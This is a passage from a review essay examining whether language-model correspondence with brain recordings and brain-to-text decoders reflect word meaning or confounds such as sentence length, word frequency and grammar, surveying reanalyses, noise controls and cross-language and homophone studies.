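On contiguous splits, the evidence still leans towards words over grammar. Hadidi and colleagues compared GloVe embeddings with their grammatical features, controlling for sentence length and position. Length and position accounted for about 55% of what GloVe could predict and more than 80% of what the grammatical features could. GloVe significantly improved the predictions in 7.6% of voxels, and the grammatical features in almost none. The ranking in Kauf's title may be right, but Hadidi and colleagues conclude that Pereira's sentences are a poor test of it because word meaning and grammar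 are both closely tied to length and position.

Some evidence supports the opposite emphasis. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The models' match to the brain tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for purposes such as reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that grammar contributes almost nothing, though it doesn't directly contradict it, because knowledge of a language's rules and knowledge of what its words mean could both improve early in training.

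Static embeddings encode word frequency and grammatical class as well as meaning, so some of what they add could reflect the brain's response to rare words or to sentences with many adjectives. Neither version of the reanalysis included word frequency or part of speech among its simple features. The result can fairly be summarized as "words matter more than sentence structure", but saying that word meaning matters more than syntax assumes that the embeddings are useful because they encode meaning.

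### A score without the brain

Another way to test an alignment score is to break the link with the brain and see how far the score falls. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, did this with all 627 of Pereira's sentences. He trained language models of three sizes to keep predicting text while also making their internal features resemble the brain responses. He measured resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems arrange the same items. The score rises when sentences with similar brain responses also have similar model features, and identical arrangements score 1.

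The training raised the smallest model's similarity to the brain from 0.10 to 0.34. The highest score one could expect was about 0.54, the similarity between two halves of the participants. On its own, this result would look like a substantial success.

Rahbar then trained other copies of the model on false targets. One version paired each sentence with the brain response to a different sentence. Another replaced the brain responses with random noise. These copies reached a similarity of 0.31 to the real brain responses. Across the three model sizes, training on false targets recovered 83% to 92% of the score.

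Part of the explanation is that CKA doesn't start from zero. Rahbar had compressed the brain responses to 128 dimensions. When he compared them directly with a shuffled copy of themselves, with no language model involved, the score was 0.204. He found that this baseline closely follows the number of dimensions $k$ divided by the number of sentences $n$:

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{128}{627} \approx 0.204$$

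With 256 dimensions it would be 0.41. False targets probably produce the remaining gain because training the model towards any such target spreads its features over more dimensions, so they overlap more with almost anything else built the same way.

The real brain responses gave slightly higher scores than the false ones, by 0.03 to 0.07. The difference was statistically reliable at every model size, so the models had picked up something specific to the brain. But Rahbar measured it on the sentences he had used for training, and it could be smaller for new ones. The advantage also brought no detectable improvement on a test of English grammar. The percentages apply to this measure and this kind of training, so they don't imply that 83% of an ordinary encoding model's brain score is spurious.

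*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes stricter tests for claims of alignment. It reanalyses already processed brain signals and model features from three datasets of people listening to a podcast, listening to stories or watching films. To pass, a language model must predict brain activity better than control features do. The pattern of its successes across recording sites must also resemble the pattern found in brains, removing a particular kind of information must selectively harm the predictions, and the result must be large relative to how consistent the brain recordings are with each other.

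No model passed any of the four tests. A model's features did better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, which would ordinarily count as a positive result. But they did not beat the best of the stricter controls in any of those 196. These controls included random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's real features shifted to the wrong point in the recording.

Jia also checked that the tests could be passed by running them on cases where the answer should be positive. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four tests. In the film dataset, brain activity from one session passed the pattern comparison with activity from another session. In the podcast dataset, however, one person's brain activity failed that comparison with another person's, so a language model's failure there is little evidence of how it differs from a brain.

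Two of the controls are also weak tests of whether meaning matters, because shuffling the order of the words or swapping features between the model's layers leaves plenty of information about what the words mean. If the real model doesn't beat these controls, the comparison gives no evidence that word order or the choice of layer matters, but the model may still be predicting brain activity through meaning. Random and time-shifted features test this better, and they were among the controls that most often matched or beat the real model.

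A month later, Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, reported a milder result from the same three sources. In two of them, 67 of 432 comparisons met the requirement for prediction, which was again to beat the strongest of the available controls, of which there were up to nine kinds. If a model's features and nine controls were all equally good, the model would come first by chance about one time in ten, or in about 43 of the 432 comparisons. Sixty-seven is more than that, but many of the comparisons share participants and models, so they aren't independent. Jia concludes that language models are useful for predicting brain activity, and that whether they share its organisation is a separate question.

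### Removing the brain from a language model

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether a model can lose its match to the brain without becoming worse at language. It should be able to if the match comes only from trivial properties such as sentence length.

Merlin and Toneva used BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of Llama, with brain images of people reading a chapter of Harry Potter or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They trained one part of the system to predict brain activity from the model's features, and the rest to make those predictions fail while still predicting the words of the text. The resulting "brain-misaligned" model predicted words about as well as before. For comparison, they put other models through the same procedure with the brain images in the wrong order, so that there was no real link between the text and the images to remove.

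They then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and the organisation of texts. Overall, the misaligned models did significantly worse, especially on tests of meaning and grammar. Training a model to predict brain activity better improved its results.

This is evidence against the most dismissive reading of the reanalyses, because removing what these models had in common with the brain recordings also removed something they needed for language. For GPT-2, however, the effect narrowly missed significance with the Harry Potter recordings and was inconsistent with the Moth recordings, where the procedure had also removed less of the match between model and recordings.

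The control doesn't show what information the model lost. Real brain images follow the text, so making them unpredictable removes some of the model's information about the text. Doing the same with images in the wrong order removes little, because they don't follow the text. Even if the brain recordings reflected only word frequency and part of speech, removing these would probably damage a model's performance on grammar, and perhaps on meaning, because so much else in a language model depends on them. A more informative control would remove frequency and part of speech from a model without using brain data, and test whether its performance dropped as much.

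Training towards the brain improved models in Merlin and Toneva's study but made no detectable difference in Rahbar's. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in almost every respect. Merlin and Toneva had over a thousand brain images per person from continuous stories, while Rahbar had responses to 627 sentences, averaged over people, and tested only grammar. Pereira's images may contain some of the same information but be too few or too noisy for a model to learn it.

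### What is left after the controls

For Pereira's sentences, the clearest signal left after controlling for sentence length and position is information about which words a sentence contains. When Feghhi and colleagues added static word embeddings to those two features, the share of GPT2-XL's success they could account for rose by 42 percentage points in one experiment and 29 in the other. The words' true contribution could be larger, because anything they explain in common with length and position was already credited to those features.

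The gain from the embeddings is small in absolute terms. With the best combination of features chosen for each voxel, the embeddings raised the average share of variance explained from 1.5% to 2.9% in the 384-sentence experiment, and from 3.3% to 4.8% in the other. Much of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict, so these figures don't measure how much of the brain's response to a sentence concerns its words. But the dispute over GPT2-XL is about a small part of the measured activity, since all of the model's features together explained only 3% to 4% of the variance.

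Some signal beyond single words also remains after these controls, though less of it. Hadidi and colleagues confirmed that, on contiguous splits, contextual models predict all three datasets better than static embeddings. GPT2-XL also predicted Pereira's fMRI data significantly better than length, position and GloVe combined, for two of the three ways of extracting its features. But adding it to those simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels.

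These may be underestimates. A model with 1,600 features per layer needs a lot of data to outperform simpler models, and a few hundred sentences with noisy brain responses favour the simpler ones. Nastase adds that the reanalysis, like the studies it criticises, included only voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. A voxel can respond strongly to every sentence without distinguishing between them, and voxels elsewhere may track the content more closely. Studies with hours of stories per person and new test stories have reported larger contributions from language models, as well as the correlation with next-word prediction that disappeared in the reanalysis. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) also found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after reducing the number of dimensions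 and changing the measure of similarity.

Controlling for sentence length, position and closeness in time removed much of GPT2-XL's apparent success, but these were not the confounds that Gauthier and Ivanova had named in 2018. The part of the signal that survived includes static embeddings, which still carry information about word frequency and grammatical class. To find out how much of that part is meaning, one could control for both, along with length and position, before adding the embeddings, then measure how much the embeddings still contribute.

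## Decoders that produce sentences, and where their meaning comes from

A decoded vector means little until a researcher compares it with other vectors. Some decoders now output running text, which anyone can read and which is much easier to mistake for a transcript of someone's thoughts than a vector is. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known example. UT Austin's announcement, *Dr. Alex Huth and colleagues publish in Nature Neuroscience*, described it as a decoder that works from "cortical semantic representations".

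### Searching for words that fit the scan

The decoder doesn't translate brain activity into words. It guesses words, predicts the activity each guess should have produced, and keeps the guesses whose predictions come closest to the recording. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers fit an encoding model to one person's responses to many hours of stories. Its features come from the ninth layer of GPT-1, an early language model.
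2. For a new scan, the decoder keeps a short list of candidate texts. GPT-1 proposes likely continuations of each.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain activity for every extended text, and the decoder calculates how probable the recorded activity would be if that text were the right one.
4. The decoder keeps the best candidates, drops the rest, and repeats the process until the scan ends.

This procedure, called beam search, looks for the word sequence $S$ that is most probable given the brain responses $R$. By Bayes' rule,

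$$P(S \mid R) \propto P(R \mid S)\, P(S)$$

The language model supplies $P(S)$, the probability of the words before anyone looks at the brain. The encoding model supplies $P(R \mid S)$. If $\hat R(S)$ is the predicted activity and $\Sigma$ describes how prediction errors vary together across voxels, then

$$\log P(R \mid S) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - \hat R(S))^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (R - \hat R(S)) + \text{constant}$$

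In an example with two voxels, the recording is (1.0, 0.2) and the errors are independent with variance 1. If the model predicts (0.8, 0.3) for "I don't have my licence" and (0.1, 0.9) for "I don't have my cigarettes", the squared distances from the recording are 0.05 and 1.30. The recording is about 1.9 times as probable under the first sentence. The decoder can't output a sentence that GPT-1 never proposes, however well it would have fitted the recording.

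### What the decoder gets right

Tang and colleagues tested their decoders on a story from *The Moth Radio Hour* that they had not used for training. When the narrator says that she is twenty-three and doesn't have her driver's licence yet, the text decoded from one participant reads "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". When she describes her one-bedroom apartment, the decoded texts from all three participants mention bedrooms.

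Much of the output does not match the story. While the narrator talks about living with a bad-tempered man, one participant's text is about what "i" do for a living. None of the three texts contains the word "cigarette", although the story is almost entirely about cigarettes. Near the end, when the narrator recalls the comfort cigarettes can bring, one text does mention "a wonderful drug" that helps with anxiety. The decoder did worse when participants only imagined a story. For example, it turned a passage about waking up to two large animals into one about a man on a couch.

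In reading notes on the study, the software designer Andy Matuschak gives a word error rate of 0.92 to 0.94 after 16 hours of training data per person. This rate is the number of word changes, additions and deletions needed to recover the original text, divided by the original's length. Almost every word is wrong or in the wrong place, though Matuschak adds that the measure is misleading for a decoder that aims at the gist. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) lists two more of the study's original scores. BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of output words that also occur in the real text, was 0.23 to 0.25. BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn both texts into vectors and measures how similar they are, was about 0.81.

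A BERTScore of 0.81 is hard to interpret on its own. Antonello and colleagues therefore report how many standard deviations a decoder's score is above chance, which is the score of text that GPT-1 writes with no brain data. Their version of the basic decoder scored 14.6, 14.6 and 18.7 standard deviations above chance for three people. These results show beyond reasonable doubt that the recordings affect the output, but not that the output is accurate. A score averaged over a whole story varies little from one random text to another, so even a small improvement can amount to many standard deviations.

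The same study raised the average from 16.0 to 23.0. Most of the improvement came from decoding each scan with many slightly different encoding models and then searching for a text that resembled all of the outputs. The researchers measured that resemblance with BERTScore, which was also the final test, and compared the final text with ordinary GPT-1 text. Some of the gain may therefore come from producing text that BERTScore favours. Applying the same search to texts produced without brain data would show how much.

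### Why fluent output isn't evidence

GPT-1 produces plausible English whether or not the scan contains any information, so the output would be meaningful even if the participant had spent the session listening to rain. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use a likelihood ratio, like the one that applied to the decoder's dictum. They divide how often output is convincing when it reflects the brain data by how often it is convincing when it doesn't. In their example, which uses pictures reconstructed from brain activity, an image generator produces a realistic picture 95% of the time when the brain data contribute and 90% of the time when they don't. The ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a picture reflects the brain data. The same pictures could give a ratio of 90 if the test were instead to pick the right picture out of 100, with success rates of 90% and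 1%.

Choosing the best of several outputs makes the evidence weaker. If a system has a 2% chance of producing a convincing result without any brain information, the chance of at least one such result in 20 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

If genuine decoding succeeds 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 2.7.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found this effect in a published method for reconstructing pictures. The method translates brain activity into features of a picture and its caption, then passes them to an image generator. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's readings across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between scan and picture. When they then followed the original procedure of generating five images and keeping the one most like the target, some of the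 results still looked convincing.

The choice of pictures had made this easier, because they fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and most groups appeared in both the training and the test set. When the researchers left a whole group out of training, the decoder often failed to assign any of that group's pictures to the right group. Yet its pairwise accuracy, the kind of measure Pereira's study used, was often still above chance. Shirakawa and colleagues describe the realistic images as a mixture of "classification" and "hallucination". An older method that didn't use captions reconstructed the main shapes on two datasets, so these results don't show that reconstruction in general is impossible.

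### Text from noise

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the equivalent test on systems that turn EEG recordings into text. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained three language models to write out the sentence each person had read, then repeated the whole procedure with random numbers in place of the EEG.

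They also examined teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test of brain decoding it reveals most of the sentence to the model. The table shows BLEU-1 scores as percentages.

| Model and test | EEG in training and test | Noise in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| BART, given the correct previous words | 39.3 | 39.7 |
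| BART, writing on its own | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus, given the correct previous words | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Pegasus, writing on its own | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5, given the correct previous words | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5, writing on its own | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Only T5, when generating text on its own, did better with EEG than with noise, and only by about one point. With a second set of reading tasks, the difference was half a point. Fluent output can mislead. For a sentence from a lukewarm film review, BART produced text about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946 when given real EEG, and about a man educated at the University of Virginia when given noise. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing during testing.

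The problem isn't limited to EEG. Suvakovic and colleagues connected fMRI recordings to Llama-3.2-1B, a small modern language model, and gave it a few preceding words as context. It picked the correct next word out of 100 in 42.86% of cases, when guessing would give 1%. When they replaced the fMRI data with zeros, it scored about 43%. On single words its BERTScore was 0.888, higher than the 0.81 of Tang's decoder on continuous text, although the brain data had not improved its choices at all. (Over a whole story its BERTScore was 0.772.)

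Zeros and noise are useful controls, but a system may perform badly on them just because they look nothing like a brain recording. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a control that shuffles the word embeddings decoded from real MEG recordings, so that each goes with the wrong word, before a language model assembles the sentence. If the matched embeddings do much better than the shuffled ones, the gain has to come from information about those particular words. The study also adjusts the language model's weight to the quality of the brain data. As the researchers combined more recordings of each word, the best weight fell and then levelled off.

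Some systems pass such tests. *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) compares a decoder of Chinese with 200 texts from a language model that used the brain data only to estimate how many characters the person had heard. The study's decoder scored higher than these texts on every measure for every participant. An older linear decoder, which also used real brain data, scored lower than the texts on some measures for some participants.

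### Paraphrases as evidence

Tang's decoder also beats text written without brain data, and its defenders can point to the kind of mistakes it makes. If brain activity carried only the sounds of words, one might expect the decoder to replace "licence" with a word that sounds like it. Instead, it produced a remark about learning to drive, which shares almost no words or sounds with the original but is close in meaning.

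One or two striking paraphrases are weak evidence, because there were many opportunities to find them. The transcript Tang and colleagues published has 59 ten-second segments of decoded text for each of three people, or 177 in all. If each segment independently had a 2% chance of resembling the original by luck, the probability of at least one lucky match would be about 97%. But they print the whole transcript instead of relying on selected examples, and they mark the segments whose BERTScore is significantly above chance after correcting for the number of tests.

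The method also makes the decoder more likely to produce paraphrases than sound-alikes. The encoding model predicts brain activity from GPT-1 features, so it makes similar predictions for sentences with similar features, and the decoder tends to confuse them. If the researchers had used features that describe speech sounds, the decoder would have confused sentences that sound alike, even with the same recordings. The type of mistake therefore depends partly on which features the researchers chose.

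The language-model features can't explain why the decoder's mistakes tend to be closer to the right passage than to others. That requires information from the scan, and a response to sound alone would provide little of it, because words with related meanings rarely sound alike and the test story was new. The paraphrases are therefore some evidence that the decoder uses more than word form, but the extra information need not be meaning. The features also reflect grammar, word frequency and style. For example, when the narrator reports a conversation full of "I said" and "she said", the decoded texts for all three participants also switch to reported speech, though the conversations are about different things. A brain response to dialogue, or to a run of short, common words, could produce that match.

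BERTScore can't separate these possibilities, because it also compares texts through a language model's vectors. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a similar case with images that researchers had built from decoded features of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions. Pairwise accuracy was about 75% when they compared the images with the targets using CLIP features, but close to chance when they compared the pixels. The 75% is evidence that the brain activity carried something that CLIP features capture, since unrelated scans should give 50%, but it doesn't show that the images looked like the targets. In the same way, a BERTScore above chance shows that the scan carried something that language-model vectors capture. Pereira's study showed the same with GloVe vectors, without generating sentences.

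The choice of language model also affects the score. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, decoded text from the same brain recordings with models of different sizes. Models with three billion parameters preserved the meaning about as well as larger ones, while models with about one billion did much worse. The larger models may have extracted more information from the recordings, or they may have produced text that scores better regardless of what the recordings contain. Distinguishing these explanations would require a separate baseline for each model.

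Antonello and colleagues also used a test that needs neither generated text nor BERTScore. They took the real passage and a large set of others, calculated how probable the recorded activity was under each, and noted where the real one ranked. If it ranked eighth, for example, a perfect decoder would need three more bits of information to identify it, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. In this test, the language model doesn't influence the candidates or the scoring, but it still supplies the features, so it remains unclear what the encoding model's success means.

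The word "semantic" may not describe what decoders do best. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used a different method from Tang's and 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people. It found that current decoders captured syntactic features better than semantic ones, and that sentences with rich semantic content were harder to decode.

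### Transfer between people and from films to stories

Tang's decoder needs many hours of recordings from each person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) tried to reuse a decoder trained on someone else. They trained decoders on ten hours of stories from each of two reference participants. A third person then heard or watched some of the same material as the reference participants, and the researchers fitted a linear "converter" that predicted each reference participant's voxel activity from the third person's. To decode a new story, they converted the third person's activity and ran the reference decoders on the result.

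Performance at decoding a spoken story was 9.2 standard deviations above chance with 70 minutes of shared stories, and still 8.3 with 70 minutes of silent films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data reached 15.3.

Tang and Huth had reasoned that films could replace stories because vision and language rely on shared semantic representations. The result is consistent with that, and the converter can't have relied on the sound of speech, since the films were silent. But the converter only has to match voxels in one brain to voxels in another. Suppose an area responds to faces in films and to emotional passages in stories. The films would be enough to match this area between two people, and the converter would then carry over its response to emotional passages, even though the area had responded to the films for a different reason. Even decoding the same content from both films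 and stories wouldn't show that the two share semantic representations, because people may picture what they read or silently name what they see, as a reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* pointed out.

### Describing videos in words

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) produced text from the brain activity of people watching or remembering videos. Six native Japanese speakers watched video clips in a scanner, and other people wrote 20 captions for each clip. A language model converted the captions into features, and linear decoders learned to predict these features from brain activity.

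To describe a new video, Horikawa's program starts from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggests words to insert or replace, and the program keeps the versions whose features best match the decoded ones. After 100 rounds, the English descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time. For videos that participants only recalled, accuracy reached nearly 40% in the people who were best at the task. Guessing would give 1%, and a language model can't identify which video a person is watching without brain data, so these accuracies are much stronger evidence than fluent descriptions that the meaning comes from the brain. Accuracy for viewed videos stayed close to 50% when Horikawa excluded the brain's language network, so the decoded information is probably about what people saw rather than the English words for it.

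Horikawa also claims that the descriptions capture how things in a scene relate, as in the difference between "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". Shuffling the words of a description, or only its nouns, made it harder to identify the right video from it. The original word order also matched the decoded features better than almost any shuffled order.

These comparisons are less convincing than they look because of how linear decoders work. Shirakawa and colleagues show that ridge regression always predicts a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training set:

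$$\hat y = \sum_{i} m_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature vector for training item $i$, and only the weights $m_i$ depend on the new brain scan. In Horikawa's study, every $y_i$ came from well-formed captions. The decoded features could therefore resemble those of a well-formed sentence even if the brain activity reflected only which things were on screen. A normal description would then fit the decoded features better than a scrambled one.

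One of Horikawa's controls supports this concern. When he trained the decoders on captions with scrambled word order, the program produced incoherent strings that still contained suitable words. Horikawa reasonably concludes that the second language model doesn't force its output to be coherent. But the brain recordings were the same whether or not the captions were scrambled, so the difference in coherence came from the captions.

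Horikawa acknowledges that the output depends on the captions, the language models and the choice of videos, and calls the method an "interpretive interface" instead of a literal reconstruction of what people have in mind. He also says it is unclear whether the method could describe an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog, or whether it relies on what usually happens. He proposes using controlled videos next, in which the same things appear in different relationships. If people watched a bird eat a snake and then a snake eat a bird, a list of the animals on screen would be the same for both videos, so the decoder would need information about which animal was eating which to describe each one correctly.

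## Evidence that separates meaning from what varies with it

Experiments on words can take the same approach as Horikawa's proposed videos by changing a word's sound while keeping its meaning fixed, or the reverse, to see whether brain activity changes with sound or meaning. Several studies have done this, but each addresses only some of the rival explanations.

### Hearing and reading the same story

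A spoken "dog" and a printed "dog" mean the same thing but share no sounds or shapes. In *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex* (Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues, 2019), nine people, two of them authors, both listened to and read more than two hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. When they read, the words appeared one at a time in the centre of the screen, each for as long as the storyteller had taken to say it.

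The researchers fitted separate encoding models for listening and reading, using the same 985 co-occurrence features as Huth's semantic map. They fitted these together with many other features, including speech sounds, letters, the look of the words on the screen, 12 parts of speech and 44 grammatical relations. Each set of features had its own ridge penalty, which addresses de Heer's worry about the smaller sets. The researchers then used only the semantic weights to predict activity during a new story.

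Deniz and colleagues found that models fitted to brain activity during listening accurately predicted activity during reading, and vice versa. In most of the regions where semantic features predicted activity, voxels responded to similar topics during listening and reading. These features predicted little activity in early auditory and visual areas. The researchers conclude that the brain's representation of meaning doesn't depend on the sense through which the words arrive.

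The result rules out most explanations based on sound or spelling. But many people silently "hear" the words they read, so a response to sound could occur in both sessions. *Convergence of Modality Invariance and Attention Selectivity in the Cortical Semantic Circuit* also tested models across spoken and written text. It found that sharing between the two was prominent for semantic features but not for speech sounds, which makes an explanation based on silent hearing less likely.

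Nearly everything else about a story is the same whether people hear it or read it, including its suspense, its pace and how common its words are. Deniz and colleagues corrected for word frequency only by rescaling the word vectors, as Huth's group had. They also included grammatical features in the regression, but some of a voxel's response to grammar could still end up in its semantic weights, in both the listening and reading maps.

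Reading and listening share more than the brain's representation of word meaning. Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described stories by how quickly or slowly different components of the language vary, and reported that the brain's representation of these timescales is also shared (*The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*).

### The same concept in two languages

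With bilingual people, researchers can change the word while keeping its meaning. They can train a classifier to distinguish a person's responses to the Dutch words "hond" and "stoel" (dog and chair), then test it on responses to the French words "chien" and "chaise". *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* used this approach with Dutch-French bilinguals who read, heard and produced words.

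When people read, activity in three regions allowed decoding across languages: the left inferior frontal gyrus, the left middle temporal gyrus and a left motor area. The researchers had chosen these and two other regions in advance because earlier work had linked them to word meaning in reading. None of the five allowed decoding across languages when people listened or spoke. The researchers conclude that the regions involved depend on the task, so a pattern shared across languages in reading may not be the one a listener uses.

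Translation preserves word frequency fairly well, since people talk about dogs more than about walnuts in most languages. Suppose that the logarithms of word frequency follow a bell curve in both languages and have a correlation of $\rho$. For two randomly chosen concepts, the probability that the same one has the more common word in both languages is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this is about 0.80. A decoder trained on Dutch that recovered only word frequency could therefore match about 80% of French pairs correctly. Part of speech also carries over between languages, because the translation of a noun is usually a noun. To rule out both, researchers would need to compare words that are the same part of speech and equally common in each language.

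Even spelling and sound may not be completely excluded. *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading* found that Chinese-English bilinguals activate information about the words of both languages while reading English, and that the Chinese information was clearer when the task emphasised meaning. A Dutch speaker who reads "chien" may likewise think of "hond", so a classifier could succeed by detecting the Dutch word whether the speaker is reading French or Dutch.

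Most of this work uses single words, but Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*, tested whole sentences. They showed 32 Chinese-Japanese bilinguals pairs of items (Chinese sentences, Japanese sentences or pictures) and asked whether both belonged to the same event. They then used classifiers to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones across these formats. The pictures are useful because Chinese and Japanese share many written characters. However, a classifier could separate the pairs without any information about what the sentences mean, for instance by detecting the reader's surprise at an unrelated item.

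Other studies have tested only whether two languages activate the same brain areas. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients*, a review, describes their results as very divergent, probably because their methods differ so much. Overlap is also weaker evidence than successful decoding across languages, because each voxel contains many neurons and the two languages could use different ones.

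### One sound, two meanings

The words "sun" and "son" sound identical, so a response to sound alone can't distinguish them. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) included such homophones in their study, *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*. They recorded 287 individual neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients, who listened to sentences while awake during surgery to implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation.

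The researchers used word embeddings to sort the words into nine groups: actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations in space or time. They found 48 neurons that responded selectively to at least one group, and most responded to only one. In the ten patients with the main type of electrode, a decoder assigned new words to the right group 31% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

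The homophone test compared pairs such as "sun" and "son" with pairs such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same semantic category. Across 115 neurons, activity differed more between the homophones than between the words in the same category. If the neurons had responded only to sound, the homophones should have produced more similar activity than the other pairs.

Jamali and colleagues also played some patients the same words in random order, which kept each word's sound and overall frequency the same. The selectivity of nine neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means a neuron responds to only one group of words. Their selectivity must therefore have depended partly on context. But random order removes grammar as well as sentence meaning, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

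Grammar is a serious rival here because the nine groups are close to parts of speech. Actions are verbs, states are mostly adjectives, names are proper nouns, and words such as "up" and "behind" are prepositions or adverbs. The other five groups consist of common nouns. If every group had the same number of words, a decoder that recovered only these word classes would get the first four groups right and guess among the other five:

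$$\frac{4 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{5}}{9} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

That is well above the real decoder's 31%. Some neurons did prefer food or objects to everything else, which word class can't explain because both groups consist of nouns. A fairer test would decode only among the noun groups. Even that would show only that the activity distinguishes broad categories, such as food and animals, not that it distinguishes "bunny" from "lizard".

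Decoding was also more accurate for predictable words, at 26% for the most predictable tenth and 10%, about chance, for the least predictable tenth. Jamali and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons use context to represent meaning. But information about the earlier words could produce the same result, just as Schönmann and colleagues found that it could produce apparent signs of prediction.

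Ambiguous words allow a similar test with fMRI. *Barking up the right tree* (Hoffman and Tamm, 2020) compared "bark" after "tree" with "bark" after "dog". Patterns of activity in the ventral anterior temporal lobe, on the underside of the brain towards the front, distinguished the two meanings. Average activity there was no higher for ambiguous words than for others, so a study that measured only the average would have missed the region. However, the patterns might partly reflect the preceding word, because it changes along with the meaning and the slow blood response to "tree" continues after "bark" appears. Training a classifier on "bark" after "tree" and testing it on "bark" after "branch" would reduce this problem.

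### The same words in different roles

"The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" describe different events with the same words and grammatical pattern, so neither word frequency nor hypernymy can distinguish them. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) built 108 sentences in six sets, with many such swaps within each set. They analysed brain images from 30 people who read every sentence, usually four times.

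For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain activity was, used several models to score how similar the sentences were, and correlated the two. Across all 5,778 pairs, every model's scores correlated with brain similarity to some extent, because most sentences contain different words. The informative pairs are the 918 within the six sets, where the words are largely the same. For those pairs, the table shows how each model's scores correlated with the similarity of activity in the brain's language network and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

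| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate embeddings for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The last model has one embedding for whoever performs the action, another for whatever the action affects, and so on. Fodor and colleagues predicted before the experiment that this model would match the brain better than the transformers, and the transformers better than the averages. They conclude that the brain uses information about roles when it represents a sentence.

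Their result is strong evidence that activity in the language network doesn't depend only on which words a sentence contains. It is weaker evidence that the activity follows sentence meaning, because the activity's match with people's own ratings was close to zero for these pairs. The negative correlation in the first row is also hard to explain in terms of meaning. People tended to rate sentences as more similar when their word averages were more similar, so brain activity that followed meaning as people judge it should correlate positively with those averages. Fodor and colleagues call the low match with the ratings surprising. They suggest that comparing many similar sentences side by side may have changed how people judged them, whereas the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

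Word position is another possible explanation. All the sentences were in the active voice, so the person who acted was always the grammatical subject and came before the verb. A response to which noun came first would look like a response to who performed the action. The graph model had its highest correlation in the visual cortex, but the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers controlled for similarity in visual areas, so the look of the sentences probably isn't the whole explanation. Passive sentences would be a better test, since "The director was brought to the equipment by the cameraman" puts the cameraman last without changing what he does.

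Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, used natural text and removed the contribution of single words by calculation. If $c$ is a language model's features for a stretch of text and $e$ contains the embeddings of its individual words, they fitted a regression to predict $c$ from $e$ and kept what it couldn't predict:

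$$s = c - \hat{W}e$$

They call $s$ "supra-word meaning". It predicted fMRI activity in regions thought to process the meanings of single words, but they couldn't detect it with MEG. The calculation removes only what a weighted sum of the word features can predict, so $s$ can still include grammar or how surprising a word is in its context. The subtraction therefore doesn't establish that $s$ is only meaning.

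### Writing text to order

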